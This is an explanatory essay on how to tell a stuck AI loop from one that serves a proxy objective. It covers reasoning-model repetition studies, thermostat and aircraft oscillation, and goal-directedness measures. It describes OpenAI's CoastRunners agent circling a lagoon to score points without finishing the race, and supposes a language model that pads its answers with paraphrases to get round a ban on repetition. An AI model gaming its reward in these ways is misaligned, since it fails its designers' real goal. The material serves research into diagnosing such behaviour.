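# Telling a stuck loop from a loop that serves a proxy objective

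## What a loop is and the three ways to explain it

A loop is a stretch of an AI system's output or action that returns to the same text, action or state again and again. For example, a chatbot may restate one sentence until it reaches its length limit, and a program that plays a video game may drive in circles. Loops that look alike can have quite different causes. The system may have lost track of the task, or the loop may obtain something that its training favoured. The cause matters to the people who build and oversee these systems because a remedy for one of these problems does little for the other.

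A clear case of repeated text comes from a reasoning model, a language model that writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave a small model named OpenThinker3-1.5B a problem from an American high-school mathematics contest. Twelve letters, A to L, are randomly split into six pairs, and the letters in each pair are put in alphabetical order to make a two-letter word. The model had to find the probability that the alphabetically last word contains G. It counted the possible pairings correctly, then repeatedly restated that each word consists of two letters in order. Eventually it was writing "the word is the same as the pair sorted" again and again, with small variations, and it never left the loop.

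OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an older case, in which the company trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game where players score by hitting targets along the route. The program found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to hit them just as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It never finished the race, but scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

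Both systems loop without completing their tasks. The boat earns points by circling, but an onlooker can't identify anything earned by repeating the sentence.

### How a language model comes to repeat itself

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the network takes in all the text so far, including its own earlier output, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling procedure picks one token and adds it to the text, and the network runs again on the result. So if the model writes an odd sentence, that sentence becomes part of the text it has to continue.

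Temperature sets how random this pick is. Suppose the network gives one token a probability of 60 per cent and the only alternative 40 per cent. At temperature 1 the sampling procedure uses those figures unchanged. At 0.5 the more probable token's share rises to about 69 per cent, and at 0.1 to about 98 per cent. At the limit of temperature zero the procedure always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. A slight preference then becomes a fixed choice, and a model that faces the same kind of decision again will tend to make it the same way.

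Pipis and colleagues built a toy task to show how this can trap a model. A walker on a branching graph moves one step towards a goal with probability 0.7 and jumps back to the start with probability 0.3. At one junction there are five exits, and only one leads to the goal. A network trained on records of such walks easily learns the jump back because it is always the same move. If it cannot tell the five exits apart, it spreads the 0.7 evenly over them and gives each a probability of 0.14. The jump back, at 0.3, is then the most probable move. Under greedy decoding, the walker therefore keeps walking to the junction and jumping back to the start, even though the walks in the training data made progress most of the time. When the researchers trained a network of about 85 million parameters on this task, many of its greedy runs looped between the start and the junction.

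In a mathematics problem, the exits are possible next insights and the jump back is a restatement of something already established. The letter problem fits that picture. The researchers cut the small model's text just before its final loop and gave it to QwQ-32B, the larger model whose outputs the small one was trained on. All five of QwQ-32B's greedy continuations avoided the loop and made substantial progress, while all five of the small model's continuations looped again. The text before the loop therefore did not make repetition unavoidable, but the small model could not find the next step.

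### Loops in systems whose target is correct

Engineers knew about unwanted loops long before language models, mostly from feedback control, which means measuring what a system does and using the measurement to decide what to do next. Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, a textbook chapter, begins with a household furnace. A thermostat compares the room temperature with the setpoint, the temperature the occupant has chosen. The furnace burns when the room is below the setpoint and shuts off when the room is a little above it. The room then cools and the cycle starts again. The temperature rises and falls around the setpoint all day, which is how the system is supposed to work.

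Now suppose the thermostat works from a reading that is ten minutes old. The setpoint is 20 degrees, and the room warms by 0.2 degrees a minute with the furnace on and cools by 0.1 degrees a minute with it off. When the room warms past 20, the furnace burns for ten more minutes and the temperature reaches 22. When the room cools past 20, the furnace stays off for ten more minutes and the temperature falls to 19. From then on the temperature swings between 19 and 22. The room ends up in the same swing whether it starts at 10 degrees or 30, and opening a window for a minute disturbs the swing only briefly. This is a limit cycle, a closed path that a dynamical system settles into and returns to after small pushes. A dynamical system is anything whose next state follows from its present state by a rule. The setpoint was correct throughout, but an observer who inferred it from the average temperature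 would get 20.5 degrees instead of 20.

This effect occurs in ordinary appliances. The University of Georgia's *Design of a Comfortable Home HVAC Thermostat* describes a refrigerator that cools its freezer compartment and lets the cold air diffuse into the rest. This process is slow and causes strong overshoot when the fridge is fairly empty.

A controller can also be limited by its machinery. An aircraft's control surfaces move only so fast, so the response comes late when a pilot demands faster movement. The National Research Council's *Varieties of Aircraft-Pilot Coupling Experience* (1997) explains that these rate limits add a lag that depends on the size of the motion, and that they set the size of the resulting limit cycle. A sudden demand for precision can produce a severe oscillation even with an experienced, well-adapted pilot. According to the National Research Council's *Aircraft-Pilot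 Coupling Problems* (1997), a pilot who intervened to steady a T-38 trainer in 1960 set off an oscillation of 1.2 cycles a second that grew to eight times the force of gravity in each direction, close to what the airframe could bear. It stopped when he took himself out of the control loop. The council's committee believed that most severe events of this kind blamed on pilot error came from an interaction with the aircraft that misled the pilot. Anyone judging the T-38 pilot's intentions from the flight recording alone would have wrongly concluded that he meant to cause the oscillation.

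*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) describes large language models before reinforcement learning as "dynamical systems, but not optimizers". The text so far fixes the probabilities of what comes next, and this doesn't require the model to choose text for its effects. A looping model resembles a limit cycle only loosely, because the text keeps growing and the model never returns to exactly the same state. A growing pull towards repetition keeps it in the loop, rather than a strictly closed path. Pipis and colleagues observed that the model's probabilities look fairly normal when a loop begins and become increasingly lopsided as the same text recurs, so the loop gets harder to escape the longer it lasts.

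### Rewards and proxy objectives

The boat's loop needs a different explanation. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, a program computes a number called the reward, and training adjusts the network to make the kinds of action that led to high reward more probable. Designers can rarely write down exactly what they want, so they reward something they can measure, such as points, length or passed tests. This measurable stand-in is called a proxy objective.

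People, too, can satisfy a proxy while failing at the aim behind it. The Pearson chapter retells a story about a new employee at a nitroglycerin factory who was told to keep a temperature reading below 300 degrees. His supervisor found the batch dangerously hot and the employee holding the thermometer under a cold tap.

CoastRunners gives points for hitting targets, not directly for progress round the course. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race, but it did not, because of how the targets were laid out. According to DeepMind (2020), the reward for hitting blocks changed the optimal policy, meaning the way of acting that earns the most, to going in circles. DeepMind treats the blocks as an extra reward meant to guide the boat along the track, whereas OpenAI treats the points as the game's score. On either account, the boat does very well by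 a faulty objective, unlike the delayed thermostat, which misses a correct one.

### Stuck, rewarded and pursued loops

A stuck loop is one that a system falls into because it can no longer make progress. The loop's effects don't explain why it continues. The small model with its sorted pairs and the T-38 are both good candidates. The pilot's case shows that a system can have the right goal and still be stuck. He moved the stick because he wanted to steady the aircraft, but the oscillation didn't help him do that.

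A rewarded loop is one that training made more likely because it scored well. The system's training history explains the loop, and the running system need not represent the score.

In a pursued loop, the running system keeps the loop going for the outcome it brings about, so the behaviour changes when that outcome moves.

When people say that a loop "serves a proxy objective", they may mean that training rewarded the loop or that the network is pursuing the proxy now. Training on the game's score selected the boat's circling, which makes it a rewarded loop, but that doesn't settle what the network does while it plays. It may have learned little more than a steering habit, so that a certain view of the lagoon produces a certain turn of the wheel. In that case the boat would keep circling after someone removed the targets. Or the network may track the targets and steer for them, in which case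 the boat would follow them if they were moved. The timing that OpenAI describes suggests that the boat responds to the targets, but a fixed circle of the right length would produce the same timing. OpenAI's post reports no trial with the targets moved or switched off, so it remains unproven whether the boat pursued points.

Pursuit can also occur when the system was never rewarded for that particular loop. For example, a system that has learned to seek points might discover a circuit after training that it never drove during training.

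Hägele and colleagues divide possible failures into systematic pursuit of unintended goals and nonsensical actions that further no goal. A rewarded habit doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it is as regular as goal pursuit but the system may not be aiming at anything as it runs.

### Useful loops and copied loops

Some loops are part of doing the job. An ordinary thermostat holds the temperature by cycling. Pilots sometimes rock the stick to feel how an aircraft responds, and the National Research Council classes this "stick pumping" as a favourable interaction. Repeated text can also be harmless. Pipis and colleagues count a response as looping only if the same run of 30 consecutive units of text appears at least 20 times. They also tried a looser rule of ten units and ten appearances, but nearly all the extra responses it caught were false alarms, such as a solution that kept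 reusing one algebraic expression. An investigator should first check whether the repetition is advancing the task, because if it is, it needs no diagnosis.

A model may also repeat because its training text did. Language models first learn to predict existing text, which contains refrains, boilerplate and duplicated lines. To test how little repetition is needed, Pipis and colleagues returned to the branching graph and replaced one training example in a thousand with a walk that only went back and forth between the start and the junction. This made no noticeable difference early in a run. After the network had looped a few times, the probability that it would jump back again rose towards certainty, whereas without the added examples it stayed roughly constant.

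Reasoning models learn from material full of backtracking and restatement. The same researchers found that some of these models loop heavily, although ordinary chat versions from the same families barely do, and they suspect the training material is the cause. Reward seems a less likely cause in Microsoft's Phi-4, the one family where they could check it, because a light round of reinforcement learning left the amount of looping about the same. That single comparison does not rule out reward as a cause in models with much heavier reinforcement learning.

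Copying explains where a repeated move comes from, and it can lead to more than one kind of loop. A model that reproduces the chorus of a song is doing what its user asked. If it can't move on from the chorus, it is stuck, even though it was never rewarded for repeating and the repetition serves no objective. Different explanations can also apply to the same system in turn. For example, training might reward a model for rechecking its work, and the model might then get stuck rechecking on a problem beyond its ability.

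### Why the difference matters in practice

A stuck loop calls for better learning or a stop rule. A stop rule ends a run after a set number of repetitions, which saves computing time but doesn't fix the underlying weakness. Raising the temperature gets models out of many loops, but it doesn't repair what they failed to learn either. For a more lasting repair, Pipis and colleagues propose finding the places in the training material that a small model finds hard and adding brief hints there. None of these remedies requires knowing what the model was aiming for, so an investigator who looks for a hidden aim behind a stuck loop is wasting effort.

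A stop rule can interrupt a rewarded loop, but training will keep rewarding the behaviour. Developers need to correct the reward and then train the system further, because a new reward doesn't change a network that has stopped learning. OpenAI listed several ways to reduce the problem. Developers could let the program imitate human players, who would mostly try to finish the race. People could also rate its runs, and OpenAI thought a very small amount of this feedback might have prevented the circling. Finally, developers could infer a common-sense reward from many similar games, although OpenAI warned that this inference might also go wrong in a new setting.

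A pursued loop is harder to eliminate by blocking it, because the system may reach the same outcome another way. If a designer fenced off the lagoon, a boat with only a steering habit would probably move aimlessly near the fence, while a boat that sought points could head for the next cluster of targets. If a language model repeated sentences to make its answers longer, it could respond to a ban on verbatim repetition by adding paraphrases, which would keep the answers just as long without any repeated sentences.

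## Stating the explanations so that they predict different things

An investigator should decide what counts as a loop before reading the transcripts or asking why the system loops. Pipis and colleagues count a text response as looping if the same 30 tokens occur at least 20 times. The choice of threshold affects some models more than others. When the researchers raised the minimum to 60, the share of looping responses under greedy decoding fell only from 76 to 72 per cent for a Qwen-based reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, but from 37 to 22 per cent for its 32-billion-parameter relative.

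A rule of this kind misses long loops. Responses in these tests could run to about 30,000 tokens, so a model that kept repeating a 2,000-token argument could produce at most 15 copies, fewer than the 20 the rule requires.

It also misses repetition in different words. Pipis and colleagues had their small model count the eight-digit numbers that use each of the digits 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. The model correctly worked out that the digits in the even positions must add up to 18. It then set the last of those digits aside but still required the other three to add up to 18, which would make the last digit zero. It identified the contradiction, started again and made the same mistake. It repeated this five more times before a different mistake ended the loop. The loop is easy to see in the transcript, but half a dozen rounds fall well short of 20 identical passages.

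Paraphrased repetition can also turn into verbatim repetition. Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, averaged a model's internal activations over each sentence it wrote and sorted the sentences into 200 groups by the similarity of those averages. The model began to cycle through the same few groups while its sentences still differed in wording, and only later repeated them word for word. An investigator who dates the loop from the first verbatim repeat will therefore look for its trigger too late in the text.

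Duan and colleagues use one rule for repeated sentences and another for repeated digits. Repeated digits count as a loop when the copies total more than 500 tokens. None of their problems needs an answer longer than 500 digits, so this threshold excludes the recurring decimals that a correct long division can produce. The choice of rule changes which model looks worse. On their test problems, Qwen3-32B looped on digits in 26 per cent of responses and on sentences in 4 per cent, while a smaller DeepSeek model looped on digits in 17 per cent and on sentences in 45 per cent.

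For an agent, here a language model that acts by calling tools such as a command line, a loop should be defined by the agent's actions. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a report by government AI testing bodies from several countries, counts a loop when an agent calls the same tool with exactly the same arguments on three or more consecutive turns. In its example, the agent typed "HEAD NORTH" into a command-line session three times. The report adds that such repetition means the agent is "stuck in a persistent logic loop", which makes the diagnosis part of the definition. But three moves north in a text adventure may take a player through three rooms, and an agent that keeps checking whether a download has finished may be doing its job. The definition should cover only the repetition, and the investigator should check separately what each call returned.

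The same rule does not catch an agent that alternates between two useless calls, or that changes one character in a file name each time. Seah and colleagues therefore also compare the agent's written reasoning from one turn to the next. They divide the number of distinct words that two steps share by the number of distinct words across both, and call the reasoning stagnant when the result exceeds 75 per cent. This catches light rewording but not a thorough paraphrase. The two measures also detect different behaviour, since one of the two models they tested stagnated in its reasoning more often than it repeated its calls, while the other repeated its calls more often.

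### Why the objective has to come first

The problem with asking what a loop could be for is that the question always has an answer. A utility function is a rule that gives each possible course of events a number, with higher numbers for the preferred ones. For any record of the situations a system met and the actions it took, an investigator can write a utility function that gives one point whenever the system takes the recorded action in the recorded situation, and nothing otherwise. The system then gets the highest possible score at every step. If it acted differently in the same situation on two occasions, the function can also refer to the step number.

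The construction works for the circling boat, for the model that kept restating how its letter pairs were sorted, and even for a stone rolling downhill. If the boat had circled to the right, the investigator could have written a function that favoured right turns. Because some function can be written to fit any behaviour, the fit is not evidence that the system was pursuing a goal. The function also does not predict behaviour in situations outside the record, which is what the investigator needs it to do.

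*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) discusses two ways to avoid this trivial result. One is to let the utility depend only on the states that the actions lead to. The other is to penalise complicated utility functions. Both help, but neither is enough for a loop. The goal "keep passing these points in the lagoon" refers only to states and is very simple, yet anyone could make it up after watching the boat.

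Before testing, the investigator should name the candidate objective by writing down a measurable quantity, how each turn of the loop adds to it, and a change to the set-up that would stop the loop from adding to it. For the boat, the quantity might be points from the three targets, and the change might be to switch the targets off. For a model that repeats sentences, the quantity might be the length of the answer. The best candidates come from outside the loop, such as from the code that computed the reward in training or from the task instructions.

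"It got stuck" can also explain any failure after the fact, so a useful version names the step that the system can't find. Pipis and colleagues did this for the problem with the letter pairs. One step towards the answer is recognizing that if the last word contains G, no pair can consist of two letters from H to L. The researchers listed several such insights and sampled 50 continuations each from the small model and its larger teacher, at a temperature of 0.7. They then had GPT-5 check the continuations for any insight on the list. It found an insight in 1 of the small model's continuations and 34 of the teacher's. If the small model's continuations had often contained these insights, the claim that it could not find the next step would have been wrong.

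### What each explanation predicts

The definitions of stuck, rewarded and pursued loops lead to different expectations for four kinds of test.

| Test | Stuck loop | Rewarded loop | Pursued loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise: make the choice of actions or tokens more random | The loop often breaks, but the system still does poorly at the task | The loop persists or soon resumes, unless the noise leads into unfamiliar situations | The system returns to the loop or gets the same outcome another way |
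| Disturbance: interrupt or block the loop | The loop may resume after a small push; supplying the missing step ends it | The loop resumes when the familiar cue returns; a block leaves the system with no substitute | The system works its way back or finds another route to the outcome |
| Payoff: change what the loop brings about | No change | No change until training resumes | The loop stops or moves with the outcome, once the system can detect the change |
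| Internal state: read and alter the network's activations | Growing certainty about the next repeat; no representation of an outcome drives the loop | A cue triggers the loop; the network need not represent the outcome | The network represents the outcome, and altering that representation changes the behaviour |

The payoff test separates pursued loops from the rest, but it can't distinguish a stuck loop from a rewarded one, because neither depends on the outcome while the system runs. Telling those two apart requires the training history. If developers saved copies of the network during training, the investigator can check whether the loop became more common as training rewarded it.

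Adding noise gives the weakest evidence in the table. Raising the temperature ends many loops, but Duan and colleagues found that loops of digits persisted even at a temperature of 1. A loop that persists under noise may therefore just reflect a strong tendency to repeat.

A well-practised rewarded loop could also show much the same internal signs as a stuck loop, because a network that receives nearly the same input each time will tend to produce nearly the same activations. In Duan and colleagues' measurements, the model's uncertainty about the next token dropped towards zero when a loop began, and its activations at the same word became almost identical from one round to the next. Those loops came from failures on arithmetic and logic problems, and the research included no rewarded or pursued loop for comparison.

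### Agents and devices

Some researchers have tried to calculate from behaviour alone whether a system has a goal. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two ways of predicting a trajectory, the record of what a system observed and did. A device model goes straight from observation to action, as in "if there is a wall in front, turn right". An agent model names a goal and predicts the actions that would achieve it. Let M_d be the probability that the device models, weighted and added together, give to the observed actions, and M_g the same for the agent models. If the two start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

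P(agent | trajectory) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

Orseau and colleagues tried this on an object moving through a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could react only to the kind of cell in front of it and its own last move. Six kinds of cell and four moves give 24 combinations, and so 4²⁴ possible fixed rules. An agent could aim to reach one of the four balloons and could make errors at some rate.

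In one trial the object ran in circles for 25 steps. The negative log probability of its trajectory, which is smaller for better predictions, was 18.01 under the device models and 37.48 under the agent models, favouring a device by more than 200 million to one. When the object went straight to the magenta balloon, the figures were 18.16 and 11.31, favouring an agent by about 940 to one.

The result for circling depends on the list of goals, so it doesn't settle the matter for all loops. Circling brings the object no closer to any of the four balloons, but if the list had included passing certain cells as often as possible, the agent models could have predicted the circle well too. Similarly, someone who considered only the finish line as a goal would probably see the boat in CoastRunners as a device, while someone who also considered the three targets might see it as an agent.

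Another trial shows how much the choice of models matters. The object headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. Agent models with a single fixed goal predicted this worse than the device models did, scoring 92.1 against 64.5, where lower is better. When Orseau and colleagues let the agent change its goal, the agent models' score fell to 30.3, and the object was classified as an agent instead of a device.

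The comparison also favours the better of two explanations when both are poor. It assigned a 92 per cent probability that an object moving at random for 100 steps was a device, although neither kind of model predicted the object's movements well.

Orseau and colleagues present the result as a subjective probability that depends on the observer's background knowledge and how they weigh simple descriptions against complicated ones. They treat the thermostat as a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is a much clearer case, because even without any search ahead, "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its weights.

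The calculation identifies whether the "device" or the "agent" description predicts the behaviour more simply, but an investigator still has to find out what produces that behaviour. A stuck loop and a rewarded steering habit can both count as devices. A habit that training has made very effective can also count as an agent, even if the network never represents the outcome.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

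MacDermott and colleagues ask how much better than chance a given utility function predicts what a system does. Their score, maximum entropy goal-directedness, takes a policy π, meaning the probabilities with which the system chooses its actions, and a utility function U. In slightly simplified notation it is

MEG(π, U) = max over q of E[ Σ ( log q(d | s) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here d is a decision, s is what the system observes before making it, and n is the number of options. The sum covers every decision in a run, and E is the average over the runs that π produces. Each q is a model of how a system pursuing U would act. For each attainable average utility, MacDermott and colleagues include the most random policy that attains it, so that they don't have to assume the system is good at maximizing U. The score measures how much better the best q predicts the real decisions than a uniform guess does.

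The paper's example is a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and moves towards it with probability 0.8. The best model moves towards the cheese with the same probability, which gives a score of 0.19 in natural logarithms. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the logarithm of 2, which is the maximum for a single choice between two options.

Suppose a system has four options at a single decision, one of which continues a loop, and it always takes that one. For any utility function that makes looping the uniquely best option, the model that attains the highest utility chooses it with certainty, so log q is log 1, which is zero. Subtracting log(1/4) leaves log 4, or 2 bits in base 2, which is the highest possible score for this decision. A system that picks among the four options at random scores 0, because no model predicts it better than a uniform guess. One that loops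 70 per cent of the time and takes each other option 10 per cent of the time scores about 0.64 bits for a utility function that values only looping.

Any utility function that makes looping the uniquely best option gets the top score. Suppose the four options are possible moves for the boat. Earning points, staying in the lagoon and turning left as much as possible could each make circling the uniquely best move, and each would then score 2 bits. Watching for longer doesn't help distinguish them, because a hundred such decisions could raise the total to 200 bits but would raise it equally for every objective that the loop serves. The score does count against some candidates, since a utility function that makes looping and one other option equally good gets only 1 bit.

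The explanations predict different behavior only when conditions change. Suppose someone removes the targets, so that leaving the lagoon becomes the only way to earn points, and the boat still circles. The score for the turning-left explanation stays at 2 bits, while the score for the earning-points explanation falls to about 0.4.

That last score is not zero because, as MacDermott and colleagues point out, a policy that reliably does badly by a utility function can score as high as one that reliably does well. For example, a pilot whose every stick movement fed an oscillation could score as high for steadiness as one whose every movement damped it. The researchers suggest making the score negative when the policy does worse than random, but use the unsigned version for simplicity.

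They also prove that a system scores zero for anything it cannot affect, which rules out some candidates without an experiment. If repeating a tool call can't change whether a program passes its tests, those calls score zero for passing tests. But they would also score zero if the system repeated them because it wrongly expected them to help. Another result is that if the boat's moves affect its points only through target hits, the best score over all utility functions of the hits is at least as high as the best score over those of the points. The score alone therefore can't show that the boat is pursuing points rather than target hits.

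In an experiment in the same paper, MacDermott and colleagues computed the best policies for a small grid in which the goal covered one, two, three or four squares. With the true reward as the utility function, the score fell as the goal grew, because reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence of aiming for it. They then left the utility function open and used a neural network to find the one that fitted best. The score stayed high, because the best policy headed for the nearest goal squares and so fitted a narrower goal that rewarded only those. A similar search on a looping system could also return a goal tailored to the loop.

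The paper lists further limits. Computing the score requires running different policies in the system's environment, which may be impractical in large environments. The result also depends heavily on which variables the investigator measures. A language model's score with respect to its own text would be of little use, because any deterministic policy can score the maximum with respect to its own actions. If the investigator doesn't measure what the system is pursuing, the score may be misleadingly low. Two almost identical policies can also receive very different scores if one early difference sends them into different parts of the environment.

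Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, propose a rival score that seems directly relevant to loops. The score compares the probability of getting a policy by drawing a reward function at random and solving for a near-optimal policy with the probability of getting it by drawing a policy at random. In toy problems with ten states and four actions, the most informative feature was the self-loop, an action that leaves the system in the same state. Policies with higher scores had fewer self-loops.

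Looping doesn't count against having a goal. If the reward lies in one place, the best policy is to go there and stay. In a world with finitely many states and no randomness, any system that always acts the same way in the same state must eventually revisit a state and then repeat itself forever, whether or not it has a goal. Self-loops were rarer among the solved policies in these toy problems, but that is an average and is weak evidence about any particular loop.

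### Failure from lack of ability

Scores based on behaviour also fail to separate what a system is trying to do from what it is able to do. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that consistent failure may reflect limited ability rather than the absence of a goal. They had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, move through grids to a marked square. Its moves matched the best route less often as the grids grew larger and had more walls, although its instructions stayed the same. Someone who measured its commitment to the goal by the quality of its moves would have concluded that it was less committed on the harder grids.

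Loops make this confusion especially likely, because an agent that shuttles between two squares may still be trying to reach the exit. Arghal and colleagues let the model see the whole grid partly because language-model agents, including leading ones, backtrack needlessly when they can see only part of it, which makes it hard to tell a lack of ability from a lack of direction. Even with the full view, some agents could get stuck moving back and forth, so the researchers stopped each run at 1.5 times the length of the shortest route to filter out those cases.

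The opposite error is to infer a goal whenever an agent is regularly drawn to something. In one layout, Arghal and colleagues placed a key that opened nothing. The agent picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and three-quarters of its non-optimal moves were towards it. Wanting the key would produce these moves, but so would a habit of fetching keys, which usually matter in such puzzles.

Arghal and colleagues note that an observer can in principle identify a system's goal from behaviour alone, but only if the system maximises its utility perfectly and keeps the same goal in new environments, and the observer can design those environments freely. They consider these strong assumptions unlikely to hold for agents built on language models. An investigator can still test ability separately by making the task easier while leaving the loop's suspected payoff in place. If the system then finishes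 the task and ignores the payoff, lack of ability is the better explanation of the original loop.

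## Changing the randomness of decoding

An investigator can test a looping language model without access to its internals by running the same prompt many times at several temperatures and comparing how often the loop occurs. A loop that depends on a slight preference should become rarer as the temperature rises.

Along with the loop rate, the investigator should record the text of each loop, since the rate can stay the same while one kind of loop replaces another. The investigator should also record the length and correctness of each response, because a model can stop repeating itself and still ramble until it reaches its length limit. A small sample can mislead. If a loop occurs in 14 per cent of runs, about one in twenty sets of 20 independent runs will miss it.

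### Loop rates on competition problems

Pipis and colleagues ran this test on nine reasoning models, using all 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the contest that the letter-pair problem came from. They sampled 20 responses to each problem at six temperatures from 0 to 1. They kept each model's default settings for discarding improbable tokens and used no repetition penalty, which would make tokens already in the text less probable.

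All nine models looped at low temperature, and they looped less as the temperature rose. Three were Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained on the output of a stronger model. Under greedy decoding, their loop rate fell with size, from 76 per cent at 1.5 billion parameters to 37 per cent at 32 billion. OpenThinker3-1.5B had a loop rate of 30 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for its teacher, QwQ-32B. A student that matched its teacher's probabilities exactly would loop no more than the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues concluded that errors in learning are a key cause.

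Harder problems also produced more loops. The researchers ranked the problems by how often a model solved them at temperature 0.8, then compared the 20 hardest with the 20 easiest at temperature zero. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51 per cent of the hard ones and 13 per cent of the easy ones. Ranking at 0.8 was sensible because at temperature zero the loops themselves would have made problems look hard.

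Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning models did the opposite and looped more on the easy problems. The researchers had to read the responses, not just measure the loop rate, to learn that the models often solved the problem, presented the answer and then endlessly repeated a sentence about producing the answer in plain text. A missing mathematical step can't explain that loop, though the models may have failed to learn when to stop.

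### When the next step is hard to learn

Pipis and colleagues explain the first kind of loop as risk aversion, in which the model tends to choose an easy move that makes no progress over a hard one that does. They use a branching graph where a walker at a junction either takes one of five exits or jumps back to the start. This graph is an instance of a general result.

Suppose there are n equally common kinds of situation, each with its own correct action. The training examples take the correct action with probability 1 − p and otherwise take an easy action that is the same everywhere. A learner that can't tell the situations apart must use one set of probabilities for all of them: q₀ for the easy action and q₁ to qₙ for the hard ones. Training minimises the average loss

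L = −p log q₀ − ((1 − p)/n) (log q₁ + … + log qₙ)

while the probabilities add up to 1. At the minimum, moving a little probability from one action to another can't reduce the loss, so the ratios p/q₀ and ((1 − p)/n)/qᵢ must all be equal. The numerators add up to 1, as do the denominators, so each ratio is 1. Therefore q₀ = p and each qᵢ = (1 − p)/n. The easy action keeps its full share, but the hard actions have to divide theirs.

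For the walker, p is 0.3 and n is 5, so the jump back has probability 0.30 and each exit has 0.14. Greedy decoding loops because it always picks the jump back. With only two exits, each would have probability 0.35 and the walker would leave. At this value of p, greedy decoding therefore loops only if there are at least three exits that the learner can't distinguish.

Temperature T raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, each probability is squared. The jump back gets 0.09 and the five exits together get 5 × 0.0196 = 0.098, so the probability of jumping back is 0.09/0.188, or about 0.48. It is the original 0.30 at temperature 1 and about 0.90 at 0.2. At 0.2, the walker would jump back nine times in a row on average before leaving, compared with less than once at 0.5.

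The exits stay equally likely at every temperature, however, so when the walker leaves, it still picks the right one only a fifth of the time. The trained network behaved similarly, reaching the goal in 5.5 per cent of greedy runs and about 20 per cent of runs at the higher temperatures, the rate that guessing would achieve.

In another version, the training walks sometimes took a wrong exit and came back, so the network could learn to try again. It reached the goal in about 72 per cent of runs at temperature 1. Its walks averaged 67.4 nodes, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner. These figures come from a corrected version of the paper, for which the researchers fixed a technical error and retrained the toy networks. The pattern was similar in real models. At high temperatures, the OpenThinker students had mostly stopped looping but still wrote much longer responses than their teacher.

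### When the same small error recurs

A loop can also arise when no step is hard. Pipis and colleagues call this second mechanism temporally correlated errors. They changed the training walks so that the walker chose among the five exits at random, followed the path to its end and returned to the start if it had not found the goal. A perfect learner would give each exit a probability of 0.2. The trained network's probabilities were slightly off, and it tended to favour the same exits each time it returned to the junction.

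Greedy decoding turned these slight preferences into loops. The network took its most-visited exit almost 12 times per run on average, and it reached the goal in only 44 per cent of runs. At the higher temperatures it took its most-visited exit about twice and reached the goal in about 99 per cent of runs. At temperature 1, its walks were as long as a perfect learner's.

The network may have been copying its own earlier choice. To check this, the researchers looked at the exit it ranked second, which greedy decoding never takes. The second-ranked exit was the same on 60 per cent of consecutive visits, three times the rate expected by chance, so the preference came partly from what the network had learned.

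Added noise thus fixes the loop almost completely when the underlying error is small, but only hides it when the error is large. Length and accuracy at the higher temperature help distinguish these cases. Real loops can mix the two, as in the problem about eight-digit numbers, where OpenThinker3-1.5B kept repeating one mistake. Pipis and colleagues sampled 50 continuations from the point where the model first reached the contradiction. It corrected the mistake in 19 of them at temperature 0.7 and in 21 at temperature 1, so the extra noise made little difference.

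### Loops that survive at temperature 1

Duan and colleagues found loops that randomness in decoding did not remove. Their test set, LoopBench, has 700 problems, 100 of each of seven kinds. GPT-5 wrote the problems, and the researchers filtered them. Three kinds ask for long calculations by hand: square roots, long division and Newton's method for finding roots. The others are Tower of Hanoi puzzles, puzzles about circles of people who lie or tell the truth, routes through grids with obstacles, and puzzles in which logicians deduce hidden numbers. The instructions forbid the model to skip steps. Duan and colleagues chose these tasks because they tend to cause loops, so the loop rates are a poor guide to how often models loop in everyday use.

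The table gives the percentage of the open models' LoopBench responses that looped on digits and on sentences at temperatures of 0.1, 0.6 and 1.

| Model | Digits, 0.1 | Digits, 0.6 | Digits, 1.0 | Sentences, 0.1 | Sentences, 0.6 | Sentences, 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 31 | 17 | 15 | 61 | 45 | 4 |
| Distilled Qwen, 14B | 30 | 19 | 13 | 45 | 37 | 2 |
| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 21 | 14 | 11 | 45 | 36 | 2 |
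| Qwen3-8B | 25 | 19 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 30 | 22 | 13 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33 | 26 | 18 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 20 | 28 | 39 | 33 | 13 | 9 |

Loops of sentences almost disappear at temperature 1 in the Qwen models, much as Pipis and colleagues found. The two groups' results differ on loops of digits, which still occur in 9 to 18 per cent of the Qwen models' responses and become more common in Phi-4-reasoning as the temperature rises. On the 2025 AIME problems, which both groups used, Duan and colleagues also found no looping at temperature 1 in any of the three distilled Qwen models. The results therefore seem to differ mainly because the tasks did.

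Some of the digit loops may be correct answers. Duan and colleagues' 500-token threshold works only if no problem needs a longer answer, but one of their published sample problems is to compute the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The root is exactly 9,999, so the correct answer ends in 700 zeros. A model whose vocabulary splits numbers into single digits would count as looping if it wrote that answer. More random sampling should not remove a correct answer, so if the set contains many such problems, the rate at temperature 1 overstates how many stuck loops survived.

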